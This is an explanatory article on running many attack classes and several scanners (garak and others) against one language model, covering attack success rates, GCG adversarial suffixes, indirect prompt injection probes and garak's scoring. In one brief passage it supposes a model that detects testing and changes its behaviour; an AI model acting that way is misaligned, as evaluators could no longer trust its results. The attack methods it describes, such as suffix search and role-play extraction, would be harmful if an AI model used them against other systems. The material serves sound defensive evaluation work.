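# Whole-model vulnerability assessment of large language models: running many attack classes and several scanners at once

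## What a whole-model assessment is and how it differs from a study of one attack

A large language model (LLM) produces text in reply to text, and its developers train it to decline some requests, such as requests to write malware or to repeat private data from its training material. Users and attackers often find ways around that training, and testing for these weaknesses is called red teaming. A whole-model vulnerability assessment is a form of red teaming in which the tester runs many kinds of attack against one model and reports where it fails. Most research papers instead test a single attack on several models.

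The target is the model, or the application built on it, that the tester attacks. A bare model and the same model with a bank's instructions and a content filter are separate targets, and they will usually give different results.

An attack class is a family of attacks with a common method or aim. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker adds instructions that compete with those of the application's builder. The injection is indirect when these instructions are in material the model reads, such as a web page, rather than typed by the user. Data leakage covers attempts to extract training text or confidential information. One prompt can belong to two classes, since some classes are defined by method and others by aim.

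A scanner sends many adversarial prompts to a target, scores the answers automatically and reports the failures. Its evaluator, which tools variously call a detector, a judge or a scorer, decides whether an attack succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the evaluator counts as successful. Some reports instead give the pass rate, which is one minus the ASR.

### The pipeline that scanners share

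*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) examines four open-source scanners, garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval, and finds that they share the same basic design. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists garak, PyRIT and CyberSecEval, together with Promptfoo, as the most widely adopted automated tools, so practitioners are likely to encounter this design.

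A run starts with a choice of attacks. Each test in the scanner's suite pairs an attacker, which supplies prompts, with an evaluator, which judges the answers, so whoever picks an attack also picks a definition of success, often without noticing. The scanner sends the prompts to the target and stores every answer. The record should also include the target's standing instructions, maximum answer length, and temperature, which controls how random its word choice is. The evaluator then reads each stored answer, in many tools alongside its prompt, and labels it 1 if the attack succeeded or 0 if it failed. The scanner averages the labels within each attack class and writes a report.

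Because the target's answers are saved before anyone scores them, a tester can score them again with a different evaluator without querying the target again. This only works if the report keeps the individual prompts and answers, since they can't be recovered from an average. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran their own experiments for *Comparison requires valid measurement* because other researchers' logs didn't have enough detail to reanalyse.

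Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the averaging step as a formula that keeps the evaluator in view:

ASR(E) = (1/N) × Σ E(x, M(x))

Here N is the number of attempts, over which the sum runs, x is an attack prompt, M(x) is the target's answer to it, and E is the evaluator, a function that takes the prompt and the answer and returns 0 or 1. The notation ASR(E) shows that the rate depends on the evaluator as well as the model. Suppose a scanner sends 100 prompts, and a keyword evaluator labels 30 of the answers as successes while a more careful evaluator labels 12. The ASR is then 30% under the first evaluator and 12% under the second, even though the model's answers are the same. A reported ASR is therefore incomplete without its evaluator.

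Chouldechova and colleagues show how an evaluator's errors affect the measured attack success rate (ASR). Let α be the true success rate under the tester's definition of success. The evaluator correctly flags some share of the real successes (its true positive rate, TPR) and wrongly flags some share of the failures (its false positive rate, FPR), so the expected ASR is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). In their example, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the evaluator is right 80% of the time on each but makes different kinds of mistakes. The expected ASRs are 60% and 46%, so a reader would wrongly conclude that one model is safer, although only the scoring differs.

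False positives matter more in whole-model assessments, where many attack classes rarely or never succeed. Under the formula, the expected ASR equals the false positive rate if α is zero. If α is 1%, and the evaluator catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures, the expected ASR is a little under 6%, and most of those hits are false. A scanner uses different evaluators for different classes, so error rates vary by class, and one class may look worse than another only because its evaluator flags responses more readily. A later section covers how often real evaluators err, and in which classes.

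N can also be either the number of attempts or the number of goals (the harmful requests the attacker wants the model to fulfil), with several attempts allowed at each goal. If each goal gets several attempts, the evaluator has to decide how to combine their results. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The older method got one answer per request, while the newer one drew 392, and a second model picked out the most promising of them for scoring. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures measure different things.

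In another test they sent each of 160 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, with no attack, and counted a request as successful if any of the 50 answers complied. The success rate was 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on the same model, though under a slightly different evaluator. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request as broken only if every repeated attempt succeeds, which suits a tester who cares whether an attack is reliable. More attempts can only raise the ASR under the any-success rule and only lower it under the all-succeed rule, so a whole-model report ought to give the rule next to the rate.

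### Attacks and evaluators, static and LLM-based

Scanners differ mostly in what they use as the attacker and the evaluator. Brokman and colleagues classify attacks by when the prompts are written. A static attack takes its prompts from a list fixed before the test begins, even if a language model generated that list. In an LLM-based attack, another language model, the attacker LLM, writes the prompts during the test.

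Static attacks are inexpensive and repeatable. A developer can send the same prompts to this month's model and next month's to check whether an update has made things worse. However, general-purpose prompts rarely fit a specific application. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that the prompts for a banking chatbot should be about banking, or else the ASR will be misleading, and a general-purpose list will contain few of those. An attacker LLM can write prompts to fit a description of the application. It can also carry out a multi-turn attack, reading each answer before it writes the next message. This requires running a second model, and the results differ each time.

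An adaptive attack responds to what the target does, and there is decent evidence that this makes it more successful. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares static and adaptive attacks on a range of defences against prompt injection. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the strongest static attack succeeded 21.7% of the time on average across the defences, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. The gap was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 11.5 percentage points. The adaptive attacks ran on a subset of only 40 vulnerable cases, because running all of them on every case cost too much, so the gap is more informative than the success rates themselves.

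*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports a similar result for jailbreaks. A guard that kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero failed in roughly one in three episodes once the attacker began to adapt. A scan that uses only static attacks is therefore likely to make a well-defended target look safer than it is.

Evaluators can also be static or LLM-based. A static evaluator searches the answer for particular strings, such as a refusal phrase or a word the attack tries to make the model say. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but it can only find strings its author thought to include. An LLM-based evaluator sends the answer, usually with the prompt and written criteria, to another language model for a verdict. Classifiers, which are smaller models trained to recognise, for example, toxic text, fall between the two. A scanner can combine any type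 of attack with any type of evaluator.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 39 used classifiers to judge whether an attack had succeeded, 35 used LLM judges, 14 matched refusal phrases and 13 used human annotators, often in combination. Only five of the papers developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave none, and most of the rest took theirs from earlier work or from the evaluator itself. These methods also measure different things. Matching refusal phrases checks whether the model declined, while some LLM judges assess whether the answer could do any damage. If a model responds to a request for fake news with an obvious joke, it has not declined and has done no damage, so phrase matching would count the attack as a success and those judges would count it as a failure.

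### A single attack in depth

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is still typical of single-attack studies in its design, although the models it targeted, such as Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and early versions of GPT-4, are now old. It presents an automatic method for finding a short string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request when an attacker adds it to the end. The string is called an adversarial suffix, and the search method is called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG.

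The method needs full access to a model's internals. It starts with an arbitrary suffix of 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word) and tries to raise the probability that the model opens its answer by agreeing to the request. At each step, it shortlists 256 promising replacements for every position in the suffix, using the model's gradients, which show how that probability would respond to small changes in the input. It then builds 512 candidate suffixes, each with one replacement picked at random from the shortlists, tests them all, and keeps the best. The search stops after 500 steps, so producing one suffix takes about 256,000 candidate evaluations. By comparison, the scan that Erez and colleagues ran with garak used at most 100 prompts per attack class in each run.

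Zou and colleagues compared their search method, GCG, with three earlier ones, using the same suffix length and number of steps for each. On the hardest task, making the model produce one exact harmful string, GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The best older method succeeded for 25% and 3%. They then optimised a single suffix on 25 harmful requests at once and tested it on 100 requests not used in the optimisation. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it worked for 84% of them, compared with 35% for the best older method.

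Finally, they used 388 requests to test suffixes optimised on open models against commercial models that they could reach only through the public interface. A single suffix worked on GPT-3.5 for 47.4% of the requests. When they counted a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked, the figure rose to 86.6%. The difference again comes from the aggregation rule, and they report both numbers.

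A study of one attack mainly reports how often the attack succeeds, using models to test it. GCG's 84% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat is good evidence of how well GCG works, but it shows only that the model is vulnerable to this attack, not whether the model repeats its training data or obeys instructions hidden in a document. Testing for those weaknesses would take other studies with different requests, evaluators and settings, so the success rates would not be comparable.

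The same attack can also vary in strength from one study to another. Wan and colleagues also ran GCG against Llama-2-7B-chat, on all 520 requests in AdvBench, the collection compiled by Zou and colleagues. Human labelling put the success rate at 4.2%, and none of the eight automated evaluators they tried gave a rate above 7.7% on either of their two models. Scoring can explain a few points of difference but hardly a fall from 84%, so most of the gap probably comes from how the attack was set up and how much effort went into it. Many scanners ship with suffixes already optimised against another model. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) warn in *garak* that a well-protected model may detect some or all of the ready-made prompts in their tool, and suggest generating new ones for each target. A low score in a scanner's "suffix" class is therefore weak evidence that a model would withstand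 GCG run with its full budget.

### One model in breadth

A whole-model assessment uses many attacks to learn about one model. The tester puts little effort into each attack, tunes few or none of them, and produces a profile of the model that gives a success rate for each attack class. With invented figures, a profile might show 3% for role-play jailbreaks, 40% for harmful requests in encoded text, and 0% for the replay of training data. The tester can use the profile to decide where to look next. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts methods that optimise for one successful jailbreak with a search for failures across many categories, in which variety, novelty and reproducibility also count. Derczynski and colleagues go further and argue that security testing should aim at exploration and discovery, and that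 ranking models by score suits the field poorly because both models and attacks change from week to week.

When the aim is to discover failures, the attack success rate matters less than the individual cases, because one answer that a person has read and confirmed as harmful is enough to prove that a failure exists. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from most of their criticism, which concerns comparisons of these rates.

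A scanner looks for kinds of failure that someone has already catalogued, which limits what it can discover. NVIDIA, which maintains garak, describes it as a first check on its models before release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gave NVIDIA 0% for open-ended red teaming by third parties. That criterion calls for experts who find risks nobody had considered, so running a scanner more often or with more prompts would not have changed the grade.

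A whole-model assessment usually runs many attacks from one scanner, so the attack classes share a report format and a set of conventions, even if their evaluators differ in quality. It can also run several scanners on one model, which adds attacks that a single tool lacks. For instance, CyberSecEval concentrates on insecure and malicious code, while garak has far more jailbreaks. But each scanner has its own evaluators and its own way of dividing attacks into classes, so two scanners' ASRs for "jailbreak" may be based on different prompts and definitions of success. Brokman and colleagues had to sort some 35 partly overlapping attack types into five broad categories before they could compare their four tools. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by collecting published attacks and running them all with one set of requests and one judge. A later section describes an example.

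### What breadth costs

Testing more attack classes with a fixed number of queries leaves fewer for each class, and the resulting loss of precision can be calculated. If each query succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of no successes in n queries is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more. For small rates it is roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. If a model resists all 1,000 queries, its true success rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety testing.

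If all 1,000 queries go to one attack and none succeeds, the upper bound on that attack's true success rate is about 0.3%. Spreading the queries evenly over 25 attack classes leaves 40 per class, and a class with no successes then has an upper bound of about 7%. The table gives these cases and two others. Its last two columns give the probability that the test hits a weakness at least once if the model has one in a given class.

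| Attack classes | Tries per class | Upper bound per class after no success (95%) | Chance of a hit if the true rate is 10% | Chance of a hit if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 200 | 1.5% | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 25 | 40 | 7.2% | 99% | 33% |
| 100 | 10 | 26% | 65% | 10% |

The row with 25 classes shows why broad scans are popular and why people read too much into them. Forty tries will almost certainly expose a class in which one attack in ten succeeds, and a tester who had put the whole budget into one of the 25 classes would most likely have picked the wrong one. But forty tries have a two-in-three chance of missing a 1% weakness, which is enough for an attacker who can automate.

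A spread-out test with no successful attacks in 1,000 queries still bounds the average success rate across the 25 classes at about 0.3%. That bound is compatible with a 7% rate in one class and zero in the other 24, so it offers little reassurance to someone whose product is exposed to that one class. The 7% limit for a single class holds only when each class is taken separately. A tester who wants 95% confidence that all 25 limits hold together has to widen each to about 14%. Lowering the limit to 0.3% for every class, even taken separately, would take 25,000 queries.

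Small samples also make the profile uncertain when attacks do succeed. Four successes in 40 tries is an ASR of 10%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 23%. Eight in 40 is 20%, with an interval from about 10% to 35%. The second attack class has twice the measured ASR of the first, but the samples are too small to show that the two classes really differ.

Running more tries is only one way to become more certain. Kaur measures the evidence in a clean result by how much it should shift the odds between two hypotheses, a risky model and a safer one. If a fixed set of prompts succeeds 1% of the time on the risky model and half as often on the safer one, it takes 138 clean answers to halve the odds that the model is the risky one, far more than the 40 tries per class in the example. If an attack instead succeeds nine times in ten on a risky model and one time in ten on a safe one, a single failure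 carries as much evidence as about 4,400 clean answers to prompts that succeed 0.1% of the time on the risky model and half as often on the safer one. Kaur presents these figures as illustrations, not measurements. An attack that breaks safe and risky models equally often would provide no evidence about which one is being tested, however high its ASR. The strongest argument for testing in depth is that a well-chosen attack with real effort behind it can provide as much evidence as thousands of untuned prompts.

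All of these bounds assume that the tries are independent, and in a scan they often are not. Many prompts in one class are small variations on a few templates. If a class's 40 prompts come from five templates, and the variants of each template succeed or fail together, the scan is closer to five tries than 40, and the bound for that class is nearer 45% than 7%. Repeating a run at temperature zero adds almost no information, because the model gives nearly the same answers. Kaur raises a more troubling case, in which a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behavior. All its answers would then depend on that one judgment, so a thousand of them would provide little more evidence than one.

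The bound also applies only to the success rate the evaluator measures, on the kinds of prompts the scanner sends. If the evaluator misses half of the real successes, the upper bound on the true rate is about 0.6% after 1,000 clean labels and about 14% after 40.

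## garak: one scan from probe to final score

garak, short for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit, is a free command-line scanner that NVIDIA maintains. Derczynski and colleagues modelled it on Nmap, which sends packets to the machines on a network and analyses the replies. garak does the same kind of thing with prompts and answers. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the project's page on the Python Package Index, gave the version as 0.15.0 in June 2026. NVIDIA also runs garak's probes in a service called NeMo Auditor, and the setup guide, NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*, lists more than 120 of them.

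One of these probes, LatentInjectionResume, tests for indirect prompt injection by hiding instructions in a résumé and checking whether the target follows them. Suppose, with invented figures, that it sends 30 prompts and collects five answers to each, and its detector flags 30 of the 150 answers as successful attacks. garak converts those hits into a rate, compares the rate with other models' results, grades it, and can include the grade in a single score for the whole scan.

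### Sending the prompts

The user names a target, and garak wraps it in a generator, its term for any object that returns text when given text. The target can be a model on the user's own machine, a commercial model accessed through an API, or a finished application. garak also includes dummy generators for testing, one of which always returns an empty string. That generator fails some probes because they present a false claim and the target passes only if it objects, so an empty answer counts as a failure even though it couldn't harm anyone.

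A probe holds an attack technique and its prompts. garak's *Writing a Probe* asks contributors for a minimum of about 30 well-varied prompts, since garak reports one score per probe and a score from a single prompt is nearly worthless. It also asks for an article or an experiment showing that the technique has worked somewhere. Each prompt becomes an attempt, the record that garak carries through the rest of the scan.

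The target usually answers each prompt several times because its answers vary. The project's page gives a default of ten answers per prompt, while the default scan in NeMo Auditor collects three. That scan makes about 79,070 requests in total, which implies roughly 26,000 prompts, so collecting ten answers to each would take over 250,000 requests.

The user can insert buffs between the probe and the generator to alter prompts before they reach the target. A buff can put a prompt into lower case, paraphrase it, or translate it into another language and back. Buffs can also turn one attempt into several, which increases the number of prompts sent. The default Auditor scan uses no buffs, so its results apply to the prompts as originally written.

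That scan is also mostly static. It includes GCG, AutoDAN and TAP, three automatic methods for finding jailbreaks, but only in cached versions that send attacks optimised earlier. One probe, atkgen, does adapt. It uses a fine-tuned GPT-2 to converse with the target and coax toxic text out of it. GPT-2 was already old when garak came out, and NVIDIA still labels the probe a prototype. When Derczynski and colleagues tried it in 2024, it drew toxic replies 17.0% of the time from GPT-2 itself, 2.9% from GPT-4 and 1.0% from GPT-3.5. They collected at most a hundred replies per model, so the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is about two replies.

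The harness connects these parts and decides which detectors score which probe's answers. In the default harness, probewise, each probe has a primary detector and sometimes a few extended ones, which the default Auditor scan doesn't run. garak's *Managing it* describes an alternative, pxd, which runs every selected probe with every selected detector. This could catch a failure that the probe's author didn't think of, such as a toxic reply to a test about software packages, but it also gives each detector many more harmless answers to flag by mistake.

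### Scoring and the three output files

Each detector scores an answer, and the scan's threshold, 0.5 in the default Auditor configuration, separates hits from passes. Besides string matchers and trained classifiers, garak has at least one detector that looks up whether a software package recommended by the target exists. garak also has a component called an evaluator, but it only turns the detectors' verdicts into results. The detector is the evaluator in the sense of the previous section, and a later section covers how often detectors are right.

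garak records how far each attempt has got with a status number. In garak's *Reporting*, status 0 means that garak hasn't sent the attempt to the target. Status 1 means that the target has answered but no detector has scored the answer, and status 2 that the attempt has both an answer and a score.

All of this goes into the report file, a text file with one record per line. garak writes a record when an attempt's answers arrive and another when the detectors have scored them, so the same attempt appears more than once. Statistics calculated from the file will overcount attempts unless they use only the scored records, which have status 2. The earlier records are useful if a scan crashes, because the answers the tester has already paid for are on disk.

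After each pair of probe and detector finishes, garak adds a record of the pair's totals. It leaves answers that the detector couldn't score out of the ASR and counts them separately. If 50 of the 150 answers to the résumé probe were unscoreable and the other 100 included the same 30 hits, the ASR would be 30% instead of 20%. A large number of unscoreable answers is therefore worth looking into before comparing two models.

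The second file, the hit log, contains only the attempts that a detector flagged. Reading it is the quickest way to check whether the hits are real, because a person can read 30 flagged answers in a few minutes. The log omits successful attacks that the detector missed. To find those, someone has to read a sample of the passes in the full report.

The third file is an HTML summary for people. It groups the probes by module or by a published list of risks, such as the Top 10 for LLM applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Each group lists its probes, and each probe lists its detectors. A group gets the lowest grade of anything in it, so good results can't hide a serious failure. The group grades therefore depend on how the probes are grouped. Derczynski and colleagues show that different lists concentrate the failures in different places, and advise choosing one that suits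 the application.

### Choosing tests by behaviour

A full scan treats the same behaviours as failures for every target, even though a dating app and a homework helper, for example, will have different rules about sexual content. Derczynski and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model without a policy has no failure mode, and garak's developers have since begun to build this idea into the tool. Their work, described in garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, was still experimental and incomplete in July 2026.

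CAS separates the technique of an attack from its intent, which is the behaviour the attack is meant to cause. For example, an attack might use a role-play about somebody's grandmother (the technique) to get the target to hand out software product keys (the intent). The intents come from a shared list with four branches (chat, tasks, meta and safety). Each branch divides into numbered categories, and many categories divide further. The category for illegal behaviour has five entries, including product keys. A user can select one entry or a whole category, and garak uses the whole safety branch if the user selects nothing.

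The author of an ordinary probe fixes its intent in advance. CAS adds a type called an IntentProbe, which can apply one technique to any number of intents. For each selected intent, garak looks up a short instruction that expresses the behaviour, and the probe applies its technique to the instruction to make prompts. garak tags every attempt with its intent and scores the answers with the detectors assigned to that intent. The report has a table of techniques against intents, so a developer can see, for example, that the grandmother role-play gets product keys out of the target but not hate speech.

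The counts in the table are of evaluations, so 50 answers scored by two detectors appear as 100. A confidence interval calculated from the 100 would be too narrow, because the second detector adds no new answers.

The developers also want to record what a target does when nobody attacks it, which they call its observed policy. If the target gives out product keys to anyone who asks, getting a key through the role-play doesn't show that the role-play had any effect. In tests by Chouldechova and colleagues, Llama 2 often complied without any attack, and a scan that reports only attacked prompts would count some of that compliance as attack success.

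CAS doesn't yet solve the banking chatbot's problem. Its list of intents is general and covers behaviours that researchers have already attacked or that people working on alignment have discussed. A rule specific to one bank, such as a ban on quoting another customer's loan terms, would need its own intent and probably its own detector. The developers also say they don't have tests for every behaviour on their list. An IntentProbe can be inactive by default, as the grandmother one is, and then it runs only if the user names it.

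### The attack success rate and hit@k

The résumé probe got 30 hits in 150 answers, an ASR of 20%. When a result rests on at least 30 samples, garak also reports a bootstrapped 95% confidence interval. A plain bootstrap draws 150 labels at random from the 150 recorded, allowing repeats, and calculates the ASR of that draw. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results, which is roughly 14% to 27% for the résumé probe.

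This interval can be too narrow for two reasons. First, answers to the same prompt may not be independent. If each prompt either always worked or never did, the interval should run from about 7% to 35%. Second, garak corrects for a detector's errors only if someone has measured them. Its developers haven't done this for every detector, and garak treats the unmeasured ones as perfect.

A plain bootstrap also fails when a class has no hits, which is common in a broad scan. If all 40 answers are passes, every resample is all passes too, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The rule of three is safer here because it allows a true rate of up to about 7%.

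The ASR pools all the answers, so it ignores how the successes are spread over the prompts. garak's developers think that this understates the risk, since an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Their second measure, hit@k, estimates how likely a prompt is to succeed at least once in k tries. They follow a method that Chen and colleagues used in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), where the successes were working programs. If a prompt got n answers and c of them were hits, the estimate is:

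hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers that are all passes. The fraction is therefore the chance that k answers picked at random contain no hit. For a prompt with one hit in five answers, hit@1 is 20%, because four of the five possible picks are passes. For the same prompt, hit@2 is 40%, because six of the ten possible pairs contain no hit, and hit@5 is 100%, because the only possible pick is all five answers, including the hit.

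That 100% means only that the prompt worked once in five tries. A prompt with a true success rate of 20% would succeed at least once in five tries about 67% of the time and have a hit@5 of zero the other 33%. The estimate is right on average over many prompts, which is the figure garak reports, but it isn't reliable for any single prompt.

The next table shows what hit@k adds to the ASR by giving two ways the résumé probe could have produced its 30 hits.

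| How the 30 hits are spread over the 30 prompts | ASR | hit@1 | hit@2 | hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds once in five tries | 20% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Six prompts succeed every time and 24 never do | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the first case, any of the prompts will work for an attacker who is willing to repeat it. In the second, repetition gains the attacker nothing, but six of the prompts work every time, and the developer can look for what those six have in common. By hit@5, the first target is five times worse. The all-succeed rule from *The Great Pretender* would give 0% for the first target and 20% for the second. Which target is worse depends on whether the attacker can retry freely. A service that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests has less reason to worry about the first case.

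garak always reports hit@k with k equal to the number of answers each prompt got, along with hit@1, and the user can ask for values in between. Anyone comparing a three-answer scan with a ten-answer scan should therefore ask for hit@3 in both. The report file can also confuse a careless reader, because hit@k is a rate of successful attacks while the score stored beside it in the summary record is a pass rate.

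### Comparison with other models

A pass rate of 80% on the résumé probe is hard to interpret alone. It would be poor if most models scored 95% and excellent if most scored 30%. garak therefore compares the target with a set of other models, which its developers call the bag. garak's *Calibration* explains that they want enough models for usable statistics but few enough to run. They also want recent models, though changing the bag often would make scans harder to compare. The bag should include models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, 11 to 99 billion, and 100 billion or more. It contains at most two models from any provider, and the developers prefer open-weight models because these are easiest to test.

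The developers run the probes on every model in the bag and record the mean and standard deviation of the pass rates for each probe-detector pair. The target's Z-score is its pass rate minus that mean, divided by the standard deviation. If the bag averages 90% on the résumé probe with a standard deviation of 8 points, the target's 80% gives a Z-score of −1.25. The developers describe a Z-score below −1 as much worse than average and one above +1 as much better.

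A target can have a low pass rate and a high Z-score, or the reverse. A target that passes 30% of attempts has a Z-score of +1.5 if the bag averages 15% with a standard deviation of 10 points. A target that passes 90% has a Z-score of −2 if the bag averages 98% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The first result mostly reflects a weakness that many models share, so choosing a different model may not help. The second suggests that better models are available.

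Z-scores are less precise than they look. If a bag had ten models and their pass rates followed a normal curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one. The résumé probe's z-score of −1.25 could then be anywhere from about −0.7 to −1.8. Pass rates often don't follow a normal curve, because on an easy probe most models score near 100%. garak's developers run the Shapiro-Wilk test for normality on each set of results. They also set a minimum standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero when every model in a bag has the same pass rate.

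The preference for open weights probably affects Z-scores too. A commercial service often has filters in front of its model that bare open models usually lack. If a tester scans the service, a good Z-score may mean that the filters work, or just that the comparison models had none.

### Grades and tiers

garak converts the pass rate and the Z-score into grades from 1, the worst, to 5, the best. The scale follows DEFCON, the US military's alert levels, in which 1 is the highest state of alert. For the relative grade, the developers treat the middle 10% of models as average, the bottom 15% as terrible and the top 15% as great. That leaves about 30% of models for each of grades 2 and 4.

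The absolute grade is lenient. garak's notes on its probe tiers define a low pass rate as one below 40% (grades 1 and 2). An attack can therefore succeed on 59% of attempts without producing a low grade, unless other models do clearly better. In the same notes, the developers propose a stricter standard for the most important probes, where any pass rate below 100% suggests a weakness that an attacker could exploit, now or later. A reader who sees a middling absolute grade should therefore check the pass rate behind it.

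The tiers rank the probes by importance. Tier 1 probes are a concern if either the pass rate or the Z-score is low, and Tier 2 probes if the Z-score is low. Tier 3 probes matter only in certain applications, and Tier 9 holds duplicates, outdated probes and tests that aren't adversarial. The developers favour probes that reveal a security risk, meaning a threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system and its data. They accept that rude or offensive output can lose a company money and damage its reputation, but they don't count it as a security problem in itself.

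Ranking the probes takes judgement, and NVIDIA's pages differ on the encoding probes, which hide a request in formats like hexadecimal. In the notes, the developers say these probes generally belong in Tier 3 under their security-centred reading. The Auditor guide lists 15 encoding probes in its default scan, with 12 in Tier 2 and three in Tier 1. The difference affects the final score, which leaves out Tier 3.

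### One number for the whole scan

garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* (TBSA) explains how to reduce a scan to one number between 1.0 and 5.0, where higher is better. Each pair of probe and detector first gets the lower of its absolute and relative grades. The formula then takes the harmonic mean of the Tier 1 grades and, separately, of the Tier 2 grades. The final score is the weighted mean of the two, with Tier 1 counting double, rounded to one decimal place.

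The harmonic mean of a set of numbers is their count divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Here is a small scan with six pairs, again with invented grades. The résumé probe's Z-score of −1.25 puts it in the bottom 15%, so its relative grade is 1.

| Probe | Tier | Absolute grade | Relative grade | Grade used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing database commands that an attacker supplies | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
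| Jailbreaks collected from the internet | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Instructions hidden in a résumé | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Writing malware | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Requests hidden in hexadecimal text | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Printing escaped terminal codes | 3 | 1 | 1 | left out |

The Tier 1 grades are 5, 4 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 3 / (0.2 + 0.25 + 1) = 2.07. The Tier 2 grades are 4 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 2 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 2.67. Tier 1 has twice the weight of Tier 2, so the weighted mean is (2 × 2.07 + 2.67) / 3 = 2.27, which rounds to a TBSA of 2.3. With arithmetic means, Tier 1 would be 3.33, Tier 2 would be 3.0 and the TBSA would be 3.2.

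The difference comes almost entirely from the résumé probe. Raising its grade from 1 to 2 would lift the TBSA from 2.3 to 3.0, while raising the jailbreak probe from 4 to 5 would leave it at 2.3. The developers intended this. Their criteria are that failures in important probes should weigh more, an uneven target should score lower than an even one, and worse or more frequent failures should take precedence. This suits security testing because an attacker who finds the résumé weakness can exploit it however well the target resists jailbreaks. With an ordinary average, the target's developer could offset that weakness by improving results that were already good.

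But the harmonic mean protects against this less and less as the scan grows. With 30 pairs in Tier 1, 29 at grade 5 and one at grade 1, the harmonic mean is 4.4, so a target with one very serious weakness would look close to perfect. The HTML report handles this case better because each group takes its lowest grade. Large families of similar probes also carry more weight than small ones. The default Auditor scan has nine Tier 1 probes for instructions hidden in documents but only two for code that exploits another system. If each probe has one detector, the first weakness has more than four times the influence of the second.

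The scale is also easy to misread, because an average model scores below 3. If a target is typical of the bag, 15% of its relative grades are 1, 30% are 2, 10% are 3, 30% are 4 and 15% are 5. The harmonic mean of those grades is about 2.3, and the absolute grades can only lower it. A TBSA of 2.3 is therefore about the highest that an ordinary recent model could get from a large scan, and a reader who assumes that 3 is average will wrongly think that the model is worse than its competitors.

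Scores from different versions of garak are deliberately not comparable. A new version can bring new probes, changed detectors, different tiers and a new bag, all of which affect the formula's result. Suppose a target passes a probe 85% of the time and the bag averages 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The target's Z-score is +0.5, which gives a relative grade of 4. If a later version's bag averages 90% with the same standard deviation, the same answers give a Z-score of −0.5 and a grade of 2. The developers expect an unchanged target's TBSA to get worse in newer versions. There is also no guarantee, according to garak's *analyze* page, that analysis scripts from one version will work on report files from another.

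A team that wants to track its model over time therefore has to either keep the old version of garak and run it again with the same configuration, or scan both the old and the new model with the new version. The TBSA comes with a checksum, and scores with different checksums are not comparable.

The developers built the TBSA for people who must have a single number, but they warn that "relying on a TBSA score instead of the run report is a security risk", and they allow no exceptions. The score is risky on its own because very different targets can get the same one. The target in the table scores 2.3, and so does a target with grade 2 on every Tier 1 pair and grade 3 on every Tier 2 pair. The second target is mediocre at everything, and its owner may want a different model. The target in the table mostly needs better handling of documents from outsiders, and its owner could keep résumés away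 from it until somebody fixes that.

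## Four scanners run against the same four models

In the second half of 2024, Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research compared four scanners by running garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval against Cohere's Command R, Meta's LLaMA 3 8B, Mistral AI's Mistral Small and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They published the results at a workshop of ICSE 2025, a software engineering conference. All four tools have changed since then and the models are now old, so the success rates reflect the tools and models of 2024, but the reasons the scanners disagreed still matter when reading a scan.

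The team reviewed 16 open-source scanners and kept the four it considered most complete and best maintained. It excluded Promptfoo, which now has the most GitHub stars of the ten open-source tools compared in Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026).

### How PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval attack and score

garak mostly sends fixed prompts and scores the answers with string matchers and classifiers, as the previous section described. The other three tools work differently.

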